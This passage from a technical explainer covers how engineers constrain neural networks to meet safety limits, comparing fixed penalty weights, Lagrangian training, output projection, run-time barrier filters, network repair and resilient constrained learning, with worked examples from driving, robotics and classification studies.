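Real detectors make errors in consecutive frames. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, show a detector that missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) proposed treating each object as either detectable or undetectable, with some chance of switching at every time step.

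Such persistence greatly raises the risk in another example, from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). A car's tracking software drops a stopped vehicle after the network misses it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the network misses 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses 14 given images in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely and the overall rate stays at 10%, the chance is 2.5%.

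The braking team can avoid the independence assumption by counting missed signs instead of missed images. By the rule of three, it would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs. Approaches to the same sign in the same light wouldn't count as independent. If the network does miss signs, the team also needs to find out what those approaches have in common. A report by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean recommends studying failures this way even when the overall failure probability is within the permitted limit, because developers can then correct systematic errors.

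### Using the limit to choose a network

Suppose the team retrains the sign detector to meet a specification that small changes in brightness must not change its output. Violations fall, but the network now misses a sign in 9% of images instead of 5%. If errors are independent, the chance of missing a sign altogether rises about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.25 in 10,000, but is still only an eighth of the limit. If tests on whole approaches confirm this, the new network still meets the assessment's safety requirement. The alert has become less reliable, though, so the team should accept the change only if the reduction in violations is worth that loss.

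If the miss rate rises to 13%, the chance becomes 2.7 in 10,000. The network then fails the requirement, no matter how rarely it breaks the brightness specification. The team would have to improve the network or change the system around it. For example, lowering the top taxiing speed from 30 to 20 knots would give the network about 4.4 seconds for detection instead of 1.2, and so more images.

The limit applies to missed signs, not to the main loss used in training, so the team has to measure misses directly. It also holds only for the use the assessment describes. If pilots stopped watching for signs because they trusted the system, a missing alert would no longer be a minor failure, and the team would need a stricter objective.

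### Scores that weight errors by their effect

Where a full derivation is too difficult, researchers have developed error scores that reflect how a mistake would affect driving. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard a car would have to brake. For a stationary object, the required deceleration is

v² / (2 × (d − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the object and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 8 m/s, a missed obstacle 10 m ahead requires 4.2 m/s², which is above their threshold for a critical error. One 50 m ahead requires only 0.7 m/s². An ordinary miss rate counts both equally.

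For each missed object, the score is the highest deceleration required while the detector missed it. For each phantom, an object that the detector reports but that doesn't exist, the score is the average deceleration multiplied by the phantom's duration. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and accounted for 7.2 m/s of unnecessary slowing, or 26 km/h. The researchers compared three detectors on a public set of driving scenes. These are the results for cars:

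| Detector | Missed cars | Total braking score for misses (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total unnecessary slowing (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but would have caused a third less unnecessary slowing. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars. Choosing between BEVFusion and AB3DMOT therefore requires a judgement about how dangerous unnecessary braking is compared with a missed car.

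Across detectors and datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. Many of the errors rated critical were false alarms, because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the path of the car running the detector. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system as safe.

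Other scores count different errors. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) evaluates only visible objects that matter for planning a path, and compares the positions of their corners instead of their centres because corners matter more for avoiding a collision. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes, since a mistake in one can make a mistake in the other more dangerous.

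The driving score NAVSIM rates a whole planned path:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A collision that is the car's fault can reduce the score to zero, however comfortable the ride. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in a simulator, much stronger than that of path error. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision term only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on the collision term, so there was little variation to correlate with driving performance, and the low correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant.

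### When nobody has derived a limit

Many teams have neither a safety objective for the network nor a score suited to their task, but they can still trace how its errors could cause harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes two ways to do this. In a forward analysis, the team starts with each way a prediction could be wrong and considers what hazard might follow. In a backward analysis, the team starts with a hazard, such as a delivery robot moving too fast, and looks for everything that could cause it, including a failure to recognise a pedestrian and faulty brakes. Neither method guarantees that the team will find every hazard.

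The team can then simulate the whole system with the old network, with the new one, and with perfect information in place of either. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 54 driving scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception but only 9 with a learned perception module, crashing or leaving its lane in the other 45. Since the controllers and scenarios were the same, the difference came from perception. Adding a component that corrected the module's output during driving made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe.

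Results like these help compare networks but don't give a crash rate for real roads, where the mix of scenarios may differ. The simulator can also cause failures itself. In *Lao Siji*, the other vehicles repeated recorded movements and couldn't react. If the car stopped correctly but set off late, the vehicle behind drove into it, though a real driver might have waited.

The team also needs to compare errors in each situation separately. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on 24,650 pedestrians in street photographs. It found 65% both overall and in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. If retraining made the detector miss those five as well, its overall detection rate would fall by 0.02 percentage points.

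With 5 detections out of 22, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, so even this small sample suggests the detector is worse in fog. The evidence would be weaker if many of the 22 pedestrians appeared in the same few photographs, because the detector's errors on them would be correlated. Herd and colleagues recommend improving the network in situations where plenty of data show it performs badly. Where there is too little data to tell, as in fog, they recommend collecting more or not using the system in those conditions.

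## Could another training method avoid the trade-off?

One network may break the specification less while another does the main task better. Before choosing between them, a team should ask whether a different training run could produce a network that beats one of them on both measures. Sometimes the specification conflicts with the task, as when a robot must copy a path that runs through a forbidden disk. In other cases the loss of performance comes from a badly chosen penalty weight or a weak training method, and the team can reduce it by training differently.

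### The Pareto front

Each candidate network can be plotted on a chart with violations on one axis and main-task error on the other. A network is on the Pareto front if no other candidate does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. If these two measures cover everything that matters, the team has no reason to deploy a network off the front, however the team weighs safety against performance.

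To find the front, the team can:

1. Train networks with several penalty weights and, if possible, several training methods, and test them all on the same cases.
2. List them from fewest violations to most, with the lower error first if two networks tie.
3. Go down the list and keep each network whose error is lower than that of every network above it.

Here is a made-up example with six networks that control a robot arm:

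| Network | Training | Violations in 10,000 cases | Average error (mm) | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constrained training | 15 | 5.2 | Yes |
| B | Penalty weight 10 | 18 | 7.9 | No |
| C | Penalty weight 5 | 20 | 5.6 | No |
| D | Penalty weight 1 | 60 | 4.3 | Yes |
| E | Penalty weight 2 | 65 | 4.9 | No |
| F | No penalty | 120 | 4.0 | Yes |

Network A beats both B and C, so the team doesn't need to argue about whether two fewer violations are worth 2.3 mm of extra error. Without A, they might have to, because B and C would both be on the front. Network E has a higher penalty weight than D but does worse on both measures, which can happen because training is partly random.

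A front drawn from test results is only an estimate, because counts as close as 15 and 20 could easily differ by chance. It also includes only networks that someone has already trained, so a better training method may move it.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the best solution

Training with many different penalty weights doesn't always reveal the whole front. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show this with a problem that has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. The main loss, cos x, falls as x grows. The constraint requires sin x, which rises with x, to stay at or below a limit.

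Suppose the limit is 0.8. The best permitted x is the largest one that satisfies the constraint, about 0.927, where sin x is 0.8 and cos x is 0.6. With a fixed weight c, training would instead minimise

cos x + c × sin x

This sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Its graph arches between those points, so its lowest value is always at one of them.

| Method | x | Main loss (cos x) | sin x (limit 0.8) |
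|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed weight below 1 | 1.571 | 0 | 1, which breaks the limit |
| Any fixed weight above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, which is more cautious than necessary |
| Constrained problem | 0.927 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie. No weight gives the solution in the last row. An engineer who tried only fixed weights would see one candidate that breaks the limit and another with a main loss of 1, and might conclude that meeting the limit requires a much higher main loss than it does.

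On a chart of cos x against sin x, the possible solutions form a quarter circle, and every point on it is on the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the zero corner until it touches the curve at only one last point. Because the quarter circle bulges away from that corner, the last point is always an end of the curve. If the curve bulged towards the corner, different weights would select different points along it. Ramirez and colleagues note that an engineer can't check the curve's shape near the limit without first solving the constrained problem.

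The example also depends on the form of the penalty. The weighted sum above rewards every reduction in sin x, even below the limit. The constraint loss that Innes and Ramamoorthy used for robot movements is different, because before smoothing it is zero whenever the movement satisfies the rule. A penalty of that kind would give

cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.8)

This is 0.6 at the best permitted x and 0.2 × c at π/2, so any weight above 3 makes the constrained solution the lowest point. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. Gradient descent could still get stuck near π/2, where sin x is almost flat, so a small step barely reduces it. The difficulty also returns if the specification allows a few violations, such as 1 in 1,000 cases, because a constraint loss that reaches zero only when there are no violations will keep rewarding reductions below that limit.

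### Adjusting the weight during training

*Lagrangian training* replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. The engineer sets a constraint level, and training works on

main loss + multiplier × (violation measure − constraint level)

It repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a multiplier of zero, so that only the main loss counts.
2. Measure how far the violation measure is above or below the constraint level.
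3. Multiply that difference by a step size and add the result to the multiplier. If the multiplier becomes negative, set it to zero.
4. Change the network's parameters by one step of gradient descent, using the current multiplier as the penalty weight.
5. Return to step 2.

With a step size of 0.3 and a limit of 0.8, a value of 0.9 raises the multiplier by 0.03, and a value of 0.7 lowers it by 0.03. Setting the step size to zero gives a fixed penalty weight.

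If the process settles with a positive multiplier, the violation measure is exactly at the limit. The multiplier then gives the rate at which the lowest possible main loss rises as the limit is tightened. In the cosine example, the multiplier settles at 4/3. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the lowest possible main loss from 0.600 to 0.613, which is about 4/3 of the 0.01 change in the limit.

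But the simple version of this cycle fails on the cosine example. Depending on the limit, x either swings back and forth around the solution or stops at one end. Ramirez and colleagues solved this by damping the updates, which makes the weight respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. The damped version found the right x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Their two other experiments compare how much work it takes to tune each method. In one, a network that recognises handwritten digits had to use no more than about half of its connections. This limits size rather than safety, but the tuning problem is the same. The researchers started with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active. They then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to the target from either side. This left 68.1%, 54.2%,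 39.0%, 46.9% and then 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven full training runs, while earlier work had shown that Lagrangian training could reach the target in one. All seven networks classified almost 100% of the training images correctly, so the experiment shows the extra work of tuning but no loss of performance.

In the other experiment, a simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes of equal size and assign the first class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried the same 20 numbers as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

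| Training | Average probability of the first class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of the 20 step sizes | 70.0% | 84.25% |

The classifier with a penalty weight of 2.15 lost 25.75 points of accuracy. Lagrangian training recovered 10.25 of them by just meeting the requirement instead of overshooting it. The other 15.5 points appear to be lost because of the requirement itself, which conflicts with the data because only half the examples belong to the first class. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty weight between 1 and 2.15 that also met the requirement.

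Each Lagrangian run took 2% to 5% longer than a run with a fixed weight. But the multiplier can oscillate, especially when training estimates violations from small batches of examples. Damping the oscillations adds more settings to tune. If the multiplier never stops growing, the network may be unable to meet the limit. A network that meets the limit on its training data may still exceed it on new cases.

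Developers have also used Lagrangian training to hold language models to safety thresholds while making them more helpful. With a fixed weight, a model that should give no unsafe answers might still give a few if doing so made its answers slightly more helpful. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a weight chosen for one task or architecture often fails on another, because its effect depends on the scale of both losses. They still recommend fixed weights for preferences with no clear threshold, but they recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a stated limit is harder to relax without anyone noticing.

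### Correcting the output

A *hard constraint* is a requirement that the architecture or an output correction enforces for every covered input. A common way to enforce one is *projection*, which replaces a forbidden output with a permitted one, usually the nearest. For example, if a network may give two motors at most 4 kW in total but outputs 3 kW and 2 kW, projection changes these to 2.5 kW and 1.5 kW, the nearest permitted pair.

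If the permitted region has a curved boundary, there is often no simple formula for the nearest permitted point to the network's output. *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) approximates the curve near the current output with a straight line, moves the output to that line, and repeats until the remaining violation is below a chosen tolerance. It also applies these corrections during training, so the network learns to make predictions that are good after correction.

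They tested the method on a wave that always stays between a known upper and lower limit. The training data contained random errors and a bias that pushed the measurements outwards, so a network that fitted them closely would overshoot the limits. The team then tested three networks on 300 points without measurement errors:

| Network | Prediction error | Above the upper limit | Below the lower limit | Running time |
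|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.84% | 15.33% | 9.33% | 0.0002 s |
| Penalty weight 1 | 6.86% | 4.00% | 0% | 0.0003 s |
| ENFORCE | 7.16% | 0% | 0% | 0.020 s |

Here the penalty improved both measures, so the unconstrained network is off the Pareto front. The rule was true of the real wave and corrected for a bias in the data. The team would still have to choose between the penalised network and ENFORCE, which removed the last 12 violations but had a slightly higher error and took far longer to run. The difference in error is small enough that another training run might reverse it.

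The results differed on other tasks. For an oscillating curve whose two outputs had to satisfy an exact equation, a penalty nearly tripled the average percentage error, from 0.34% to 0.94%, without reducing the average violation. ENFORCE lowered the error to 0.06% and satisfied the equation to within its tolerance. But in a simulated distillation process, the unconstrained network predicted best, and ENFORCE's mean squared error was 58% higher than that network's. The unconstrained network's largest violation there was about 0.003, so the engineer would need to know whether a violation that small matters.

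Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, used a similar series of corrections to plan a simulated robot's route around an obstacle. Across 100 starting positions, plans from a penalised network scored on average 24.8% worse than the best plans a conventional solver could find, compared with 1.4% worse for plans from the corrected network. The largest breach of the obstacle rule fell from 0.045 to 0.006. It didn't reach zero because the method is proven only to shrink violations towards zero as the number of corrections grows, and the team stopped at 500.

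Projection can also be slow when many rules apply. The nearest permitted output may lie on the boundary of one rule or at a corner where several boundaries meet. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a candidate output for each relevant combination of rules and chooses the nearest one that satisfies them all. One test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations had 1,023 combinations. The network took about 1.3 seconds to solve the test problems, compared with 26 seconds for a conventional solver and about a millisecond for a penalised network that broke the equations every time. Checking fewer combinations cut CAffNet's time to 0.7 seconds and gave the same results.

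### Building the proof into training

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) uses a network designed to be easier to verify, which avoids the need to correct each output. Just before the last layer, the network clips its internal numbers to keep them between calculated upper and lower bounds. The last layer is a linear formula, so a solver can check every combination of numbers within those bounds without analysing the rest of the network.

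After each training step, the solver looks for a combination that would break the rule, and the algorithm makes the smallest change to the last layer that fixes the cases found. At the end of training, the algorithm repeats this process until no such combination remains. The check is cautious because it includes combinations that the network may never produce. The process can reach its iteration limit without finding a safe network, although every network in the published experiments passed.

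One test used 25 time series and required consecutive forecasts to differ by no more than a set amount. In others, a classifier could not give an item two incompatible labels. SMLE was usually slightly less accurate than the alternatives, but sometimes more accurate. It took about twice as long to run as an ordinary network, while correcting the labels after prediction took up to about 8,000 times as long on the hardest rules.

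Francobaldi and Lombardi also tried correcting only the training data, so that every example satisfied the rule. In the worst cases, the resulting network still broke the rule on more than half of the test examples.

### Run-time filters

The run-time filter described earlier blocks risky outputs, but a filter can also correct them. For robots, engineers often base the correction on a *control barrier function*, a function h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the network's command that satisfies

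rate of change of h ≥ −ω × h

Here ω is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and ω is 0.1 per second, a robot 1 m away may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. With ω = 10, it may approach at up to 10 m/s, but must still slow down as h gets closer to zero.

The choice of ω can have a large effect on performance. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with a network that learned its commands and the strictness of the rule together. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The cost measures how far the robot's commands differed from those of a simple controller that ignored safety.

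| Method | Cost | Violations | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, ω = 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% | 14.5 s |
| Filter, ω = 10 | 379 | 0% | 13.6 s |
| Network trained with a penalty | 19 million | 2.67% | 0.4 s |
| Network and rule trained together | 226 | 0% | 11.3 s |

A team that tried only the first filter could have overestimated the performance loss from safety almost fivefold. With that filter's setting, the robot was too cautious to reach the goal. Changing one number removed most of the extra loss, and joint training reduced it further. The 226 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 95, so an individual run could come close to the better filter's result.

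A filter can also act too late. Elsewhere in the same study, a network trained with a penalty steered the robot towards a gap between obstacles, and the filter prevented a collision but left the robot trapped. The jointly trained network avoided the gap. When the researchers added CAffNet's projection to a network that had already been trained, instead of including it in training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

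Separate filters can still be a reasonable choice, because a team can add one to a network that it can't retrain and can test the filter on its own. But the team should measure how well the network and filter perform together, because the network's original main loss doesn't include the filter's interventions.

### Repairing a trained network

A team that already has a good network may want to remove its violations while keeping the rest of its behaviour. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) automates this by repeatedly searching for inputs where the network breaks the specification, then retraining it on its original data with an added penalty for violations on those inputs. If those inputs still cause violations, SpecRepair doubles the penalty weight and retrains the network. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that there are none.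 If the verifier finds a violation, the loop continues.

They tested this on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most of the repairs concerned a rule that the network must never rank "clear of conflict" last when another aircraft is far away and much slower. SpecRepair produced a verified network in 28 of 36 cases, ran out of time in six, and ended with an inconclusive proof in two. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs.

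A rival method repaired 29 cases, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6% of inputs. Both methods could make about the same number of networks safe, so most of the extra change in behaviour came from the choice of method. Agreement with the originals doesn't measure how good the advice was. The original training data weren't public, so the researchers compared the networks on inputs spread evenly over the possible range, which may not resemble the inputs in real flights.

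A repair can also lower accuracy more when it covers more inputs. A digit-recognition network had 97.8% accuracy before repair. Its median accuracy was 96.0% after a repair that protected its answer for one image against small changes in the image, and 93.1% after SpecRepair protected ten images at once.

### When enforcement makes the network worse

Some methods provide a guarantee but train a much worse network. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) used a logic solver to choose the weights of the last layer so that the network would satisfy a rule for every input in a stated range, and trained the other layers with gradient descent.

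In one task, a network predicted five types of household spending, and the total could not exceed the household's income. DeepSaDe guaranteed this, but its mean squared error was 38.4, compared with 30.5 for a penalised network. The penalised network's predictions satisfied the rules in 93.5% of cases, but for 97% of the households in the data, a verifier could find a nearby input that led to a violation.

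The loss was larger in a task where a network had to read four handwritten digits and follow a rule that the digits in its answer sum to more than 10. DeepSaDe read all four correctly in 6.6% of cases, and an ordinary network did so in 23.9%. DeepSaDe also took about 63 hours to train, compared with less than one hour for the ordinary network. The researchers measured accuracy only on cases where the correct answer satisfied the rule, so a network could have obeyed the rule and still scored 100%. A better training method might therefore have reduced the loss.

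Even with this method, enforcement sometimes did better than a penalty. On the task of predicting how people ranked types of sushi, a network trained with a penalty strong enough to make every test prediction a valid ranking got only 4.1% of the rankings exactly right. DeepSaDe also produced only valid rankings, and got 11.1% exactly right.

Performance can also appear to drop because a safe network is compared with one that ignores the rule. In the CAffNet robot experiment, enforcing the constraints roughly doubled the average cost, from about 440,000 to 860,000. The penalised network had the lower cost, but it broke 2.6% of the constraints and drove through an obstacle in the example that Zhao and colleagues show. Its cost isn't a useful target if the robot must avoid collisions. A conventional planner that obeys the same rules would be a fairer comparison because it would show how much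 performance is possible without breaking them.

### What a guarantee depends on

Like the proofs discussed earlier, a hard constraint covers only the rules someone wrote down. It also doesn't ensure useful behaviour, since a robot stuck in front of an obstacle may satisfy every safety rule indefinitely.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the network's inputs and the system it controls. If DeepSaDe takes its input range from the smallest and largest values in the training data, the guarantee may not cover an unusual input. ENFORCE's corrections for curved boundaries may fail if the first prediction is too far from the permitted region. A barrier function relies on equations for the robot's motion, which may be wrong if the wheels slip. Its proof also treats motion as continuous, although the computer sends commands at intervals. SMLE's proof does not fully account for rounding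 errors in computer arithmetic.

Most of these methods also assume that a permitted output exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle appears 10 m ahead. Even with no reaction time, it would need to brake at 20 m/s² to stop in time, about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. If it can't steer around the obstacle, no command satisfies both the collision rule and the braking limit, so projection can't find a permitted output. The team must decide in advance what the car should do then, such as brake as hard as possible, and test that behaviour separately.

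## Should the safety limit be fixed before training or weighed afterwards?

A better training method can reduce violations with less loss of performance, but the team must still decide how many violations to accept. The team can set a limit before training and choose the best-performing network that meets it. Or it can train networks first, see how much performance drops with each reduction in violations, and then decide.

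### The case for fixing the limit first

Suppose a bank wants its loan classifier to have the same rate of wrongful rejections for women and men. Its engineers add the gap between the two rates to the main loss, with a penalty weight of 5. Accuracy is disappointing, so someone lowers the weight to 3. Accuracy recovers but the gap widens, and the training log records the change only as one of dozens of changed settings.

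Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights weaken accountability because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. If the bank had instead required that the gap not exceed 1 percentage point, the classifier would either meet that limit or fail it. An auditor could check the result, a customer could object to the limit, and an engineer who wanted 2 points would have to ask for a different requirement.

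A limit is also easier to choose than a weight, because its units mean something to people outside the team. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using simulated job applicants, whose aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. Fitting a straight line to the data gave predictions that favoured one group over the other by 0.67 on average. Reducing this to 0.1 required a penalty weight of about 4.9. The researchers could find that weight only because they could simulate as much new data as they liked. A real employer couldn't do that, but could still set the limit at 0.1.

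Fixing the limit before training also guards against wishful thinking. A team that has seen the results knows which limit would let its favourite network pass, and may choose that limit for this reason.

Accountability comes from stating a safety limit and testing against it, which a team can do however it trains its networks. It could publish a limit, train ten networks with a fixed penalty weight on violations, and reject those that exceed the limit. This may take more training runs, but changing a penalty weight wouldn't relax the limit. A team could still quietly make the limit easier to meet by removing difficult test cases, so it needs to record the test distribution and the violation measure along with the limit.

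As noted earlier, Ramirez and colleagues don't extend this argument to preferences or rough proxy measures, where a hard limit could draw a sharper line than the problem justifies. They also answer four practical objections:

- **Fixed weights are convenient.** Lagrangian training can use most of the same software.
- **Fixed weights often work well enough.** An acceptable compromise may still break the requirement.
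- **Constrained problems are hard to solve.** Training can oscillate or even diverge, but a weighted sum is just as irregular and adds the difficulty of choosing the weight.
- **A network may meet the limit in training and break it on new cases.** A network trained with a penalty may do the same.

The last reply is correct, but it means that training a network under a limit isn't evidence that the network meets it. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) adds that the usual Lagrangian methods can reach the right loss value without guaranteeing that the resulting network satisfies the constraints.

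### The case for weighing afterwards

A safety limit needs a good reason for its value, and often there isn't one. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) point out in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that suitable limits are hard to choose before training because nobody yet knows how they will affect performance.

In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) trained networks to classify handwritten digits. A classifier should still recognise a rotated, shifted or enlarged digit, but it isn't obvious how strictly to require this. The researchers set the same limit on the loss for each kind of change. On randomly shifted digits, the network trained with these limits classified 93.74% correctly, compared with 94.64% for one trained without them. A third network, whose training relaxed the limits where they hurt performance, reached 95.21%. The differences are small,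 but they show that a sensible requirement can lower accuracy if its limit is badly chosen.

Performance can also worsen steeply as the limit tightens. In a made-up example, the lowest average error a robot arm can achieve is 3 + 20/v millimetres, where v is the number of violations per 10,000 cases. Reducing violations from 20 to 10 raises the error from 4 mm to 5 mm, reducing them to 5 raises it to 7 mm, and reducing them to 2 raises it to 13 mm. A manager who chose a limit of 2 rather than 20 because it sounded safe would more than triple the error without knowing it. If no network could get below 3 violations, training could never meet the limit of 2.

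Researchers sometimes choose a limit by comparing how well networks perform when trained under different limits. Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, limited the average error at each step of a forecast. They based the limits on the errors of an unconstrained network, tried six values, and reported results for the one that performed best. This is reasonable for forecasting, but if a team chose a safety limit this way and published only the final number, readers might think it came from an analysis of the danger.

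### Putting a price on relaxing the limit

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon propose a middle course called *resilient constrained learning*. The engineer sets a limit and a penalty for exceeding it, and the training algorithm determines how far to relax the limit.

Let u be the relaxation, so that the violation measure may reach the limit plus u. Let P(u) be the lowest main loss that any network can achieve under that relaxed limit. P(u) never rises as u grows, because every network that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The engineer supplies a relaxation cost h(u), which is zero at u = 0 and then rises, at a rate that never falls. The algorithm looks for the u that minimises

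P(u) + h(u)

A little more relaxation lowers the main loss at the rate −P′(u), where P′ is the slope of P, and raises the relaxation cost at the rate h′(u). As long as the first rate is higher, more relaxation lowers the total. Once the second is higher, the limit has become too loose. The best relaxation is therefore where the two rates are equal:

−P′(u) = h′(u)

Suppose the robot arm's stated limit is 5 violations per 10,000. Then P(u) = 3 + 20/(5 + u), and the error falls at the rate 20/(5 + u)². If the engineer sets the penalty for relaxing the limit by u at 0.02u² mm, the penalty rises at the rate 0.04u.

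| Permitted violations per 10,000 | Relaxation u | Lowest error (mm) | Gain from one more violation (mm) | Cost of one more violation (mm) | Error plus relaxation cost (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 5.86 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.50 |
| 15 | 10 | 4.33 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 6.33 |
| 20 | 15 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8.50 |

The rates in the gain and cost columns are equal at 10 violations, twice the stated limit, and the total is lowest there.

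Hounie and colleagues adjust u during training, together with the network's parameters and the Lagrange multiplier, so the team doesn't need to draw this curve by solving a separate training problem for every limit. If the multiplier is higher than the marginal cost of relaxation, u rises. Otherwise, it falls.

The method still produces a network when the stated limit is infeasible. Suppose every network has more than 7 violations, and the lowest error with v violations is 3 + 20/(v − 7) mm. No network meets the limit of 5, but the two rates balance at about 14 violations and an error of 5.7 mm. An engineer should treat this result as a warning, because 14 is almost three times the permitted number of violations and nothing in the calculation shows that it is safe.

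### The engineer still has to choose the cost

In resilient learning, the engineer chooses a relaxation cost instead of a penalty weight. Raising this cost tenfold, to 0.2u², moves the balance from 10 violations to about 6.3 and increases the error from 5 mm to 6.2 mm. The limit has no effect when the relaxation cost is zero, and the method approaches a hard limit as the cost grows without bound.

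The shape of the cost function also matters. Hounie and colleagues show that a cost proportional to u is equivalent to a fixed penalty weight, provided the network's violations don't fall below the stated limit. In the robot example, a fixed penalty of 0.2 mm per violation also gives 10 violations. But if no network can have fewer than 7 violations, the same fixed penalty allows 17, while the quadratic cost allows 14 because it penalizes each further violation more than the last.

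A quadratic penalty for relaxing the safety limit has a drawback. Its slope is zero at zero relaxation, so the first small relaxation adds almost no penalty, and the algorithm will exceed any limit that reduces performance. An engineer who wants the limit to hold unless it reduces performance severely needs a penalty that rises steeply from the start. In the original robot example, an initial slope above 0.8 mm per violation would keep the limit at 5.

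Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) use a proportional cost in this way in *Everywhere Learning*. They set a separate limit for every training example and show that the cost is equivalent to capping each example's multiplier. If the multiplier stays below the cap, the limit stays where the engineer set it. The algorithm therefore tends to relax only a few limits, the ones that would reduce performance most if they were met.

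Separate limits matter because an average can hide dangerous cases. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) train language models to refuse each harmful request with at least a set probability, and each harmless request with at most a second set probability. Requiring this for only most requests would put no limit on how severe the remaining violations could be. They instead penalize each relaxation of a limit according to its size, which discourages both frequent and severe violations. In tests on small language models, this reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance.

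All these methods relax the requirements that are hardest to meet, which may also be the most important ones. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon tested theirs on *federated learning*, in which many organisations or devices, called clients, train one network without pooling their data. The original limit kept each client's loss close to the average. The algorithm relaxed this limit most for clients with many examples from rare classes, weakening the protection it would have given them.

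The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with the same rank. Across four tests, 77% to 94% did better with the relaxed limits. The largest gain in each test was between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, and the largest loss was between 9.1 and 23.3 points. For a photo-sorting service, this might be a good trade. If the clients were hospitals, relaxing the limits could leave one with a dangerously poor diagnostic tool so that the others could gain a point or two. Nor should a limit on missing pedestrians in fog be relaxed just because it is difficult to meet. The engineer would have to give that limit a much higher relaxation cost or exclude it from relaxation.

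### The multiplier as a marginal price

The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the main loss rises as the limit tightens. In the robot example, it is 0.8 mm per violation at the original limit of 5. At the balance point, it is 0.2 mm per violation, which equals the marginal harm of relaxing the limit.

This reading is only valid under certain conditions:

1. The curve P(u) must be convex, which means that each further relaxation gains no more than the one before. If the curve bends the other way, as in the earlier cosine example, the point where the two rates match can even be the worst choice.
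2. For some finite relaxation, it must be possible to meet all the limits with room to spare.
3. The network must be flexible enough to come close to the best possible solution, and training must find that solution. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, restate a theorem under which the error from using multipliers shrinks as networks become more flexible and training data more plentiful.

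If the multiplier is still swinging up and down or growing when training stops, its last value isn't a reliable price.

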